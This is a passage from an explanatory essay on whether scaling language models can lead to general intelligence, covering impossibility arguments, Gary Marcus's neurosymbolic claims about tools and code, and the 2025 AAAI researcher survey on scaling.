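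Language models also pass the fourth step's test on one kind of human behaviour, writing. Chinchilla typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 15%, while picking at random from tens of thousands of tokens would be right less than 0.01% of the time. This makes it hard to accept the claim by van Rooij and colleagues that learned systems fail to capture human behaviour "even approximately", though it can't refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with n.

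The proof rules out a fast method that can learn any pattern, but it doesn't rule out one suited to human behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that such a method exists for general intelligence, and he agrees that no proof makes AGI inevitable.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes a different impossibility claim, that mathematics can't adequately model the systems that produce general intelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thought is computation, so the two arguments start from opposite assumptions. Critics of the 2026 argument reply that brains are physical and that computers can simulate physical systems. They also cite theorems that neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. Those theorems show that a suitable network exists, but not that training would find it.

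### Do tools and code count as symbolic AI?

Marcus thinks scaling alone won't be enough. In a 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argues that neural networks are good at learning but weak at generalising, while symbolic systems, such as equations and ordinary computer programs, have the opposite strengths. For example, a multiplication rule with variables works for numbers of any size, whereas GPT-3, which had only learned from examples, usually failed to add five-digit numbers.

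In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) recommend combining neural networks with symbolic methods. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, already does this. The software around its model includes a long set of hand-written if-then rules with 486 branch points. His other examples are AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, and Code Interpreter, which lets a chatbot run programs.

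If any combination of a network and a symbolic program counts, he is right about today's leading systems. A model that writes a line of code to multiply two long numbers gets an exact answer from the computer, and the Lean checker rejected any faulty step in the Riemann proof. The systems that achieved the most in 2026 therefore combined scaled-up predictors with symbolic programs.

But this doesn't show that networks need symbolic rules built into them. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton's view that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". His objection applies to Claude Code's hand-written rules, but much less to a general programming language, which contains no advice about how to solve a particular problem. The model learned to decide when to write a program and what the program should do through pretraining and reinforcement learning.

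Large pretrained models far outscored AlexNot's hand-written rules on the ARC puzzles, which counts against the idea that people must supply the rules. But those scores don't measure how much the large models gain from running code. Researchers could find out by testing the same model with and without tools on increasingly long problems. Marcus himself says in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that combining neural and symbolic approaches is only a starting point. The robot-planning system he praises there used nearly a hundred times less energy than its rival, but its designers built it for one purpose.

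### What 76% of researchers doubted

AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, published a survey on the future of the field in March 2025. The survey asked whether "scaling up" current AI approaches could lead to AGI, and 76% of those who answered said this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to Landymore in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*.

The Decoder reports that the survey had 475 participants, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America. Another 19% worked in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The results therefore reflect the opinions of academics more than those of the people building the largest models. The survey also predates most of the reinforcement learning and agent results now relevant to the question.

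The wording allows very different reasons for doubt. "Current approaches" is broader than language models, and it is unclear whether scaling them up includes giving them tools or more reinforcement learning. A researcher who expects progress to stall and one who thinks intelligence requires a body could both have answered "very unlikely", though only the first would be predicting what the models will be able to do.

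| Reason for doubt | Kind of disagreement | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unreliable on unfamiliar work | Factual | New tasks, graded by the standard for human employees |
| Networks need built-in symbolic rules | Factual | Comparable systems with and without such rules |
| Models don't keep what they learn in their weights | About definitions, since most people accept the fact | A decision on whether saved notes count as memory |
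| Intelligence requires a body or goals of its own | About definitions | No test of a chatbot's answers |
| A system that only predicts tokens can't be intelligent | About definitions | No test of behaviour alone |

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) combines the two kinds of disagreement. It accepts that larger models score better on benchmarks, but argues that these gains don't show that a model meets the structural requirements of general intelligence, because the benchmarks don't test all of them. Whether a benchmark tests a given requirement is a factual question, unlike the choice of requirements. A survey could separate the two disagreements by asking when a system trained with specified methods will pass a specific test.
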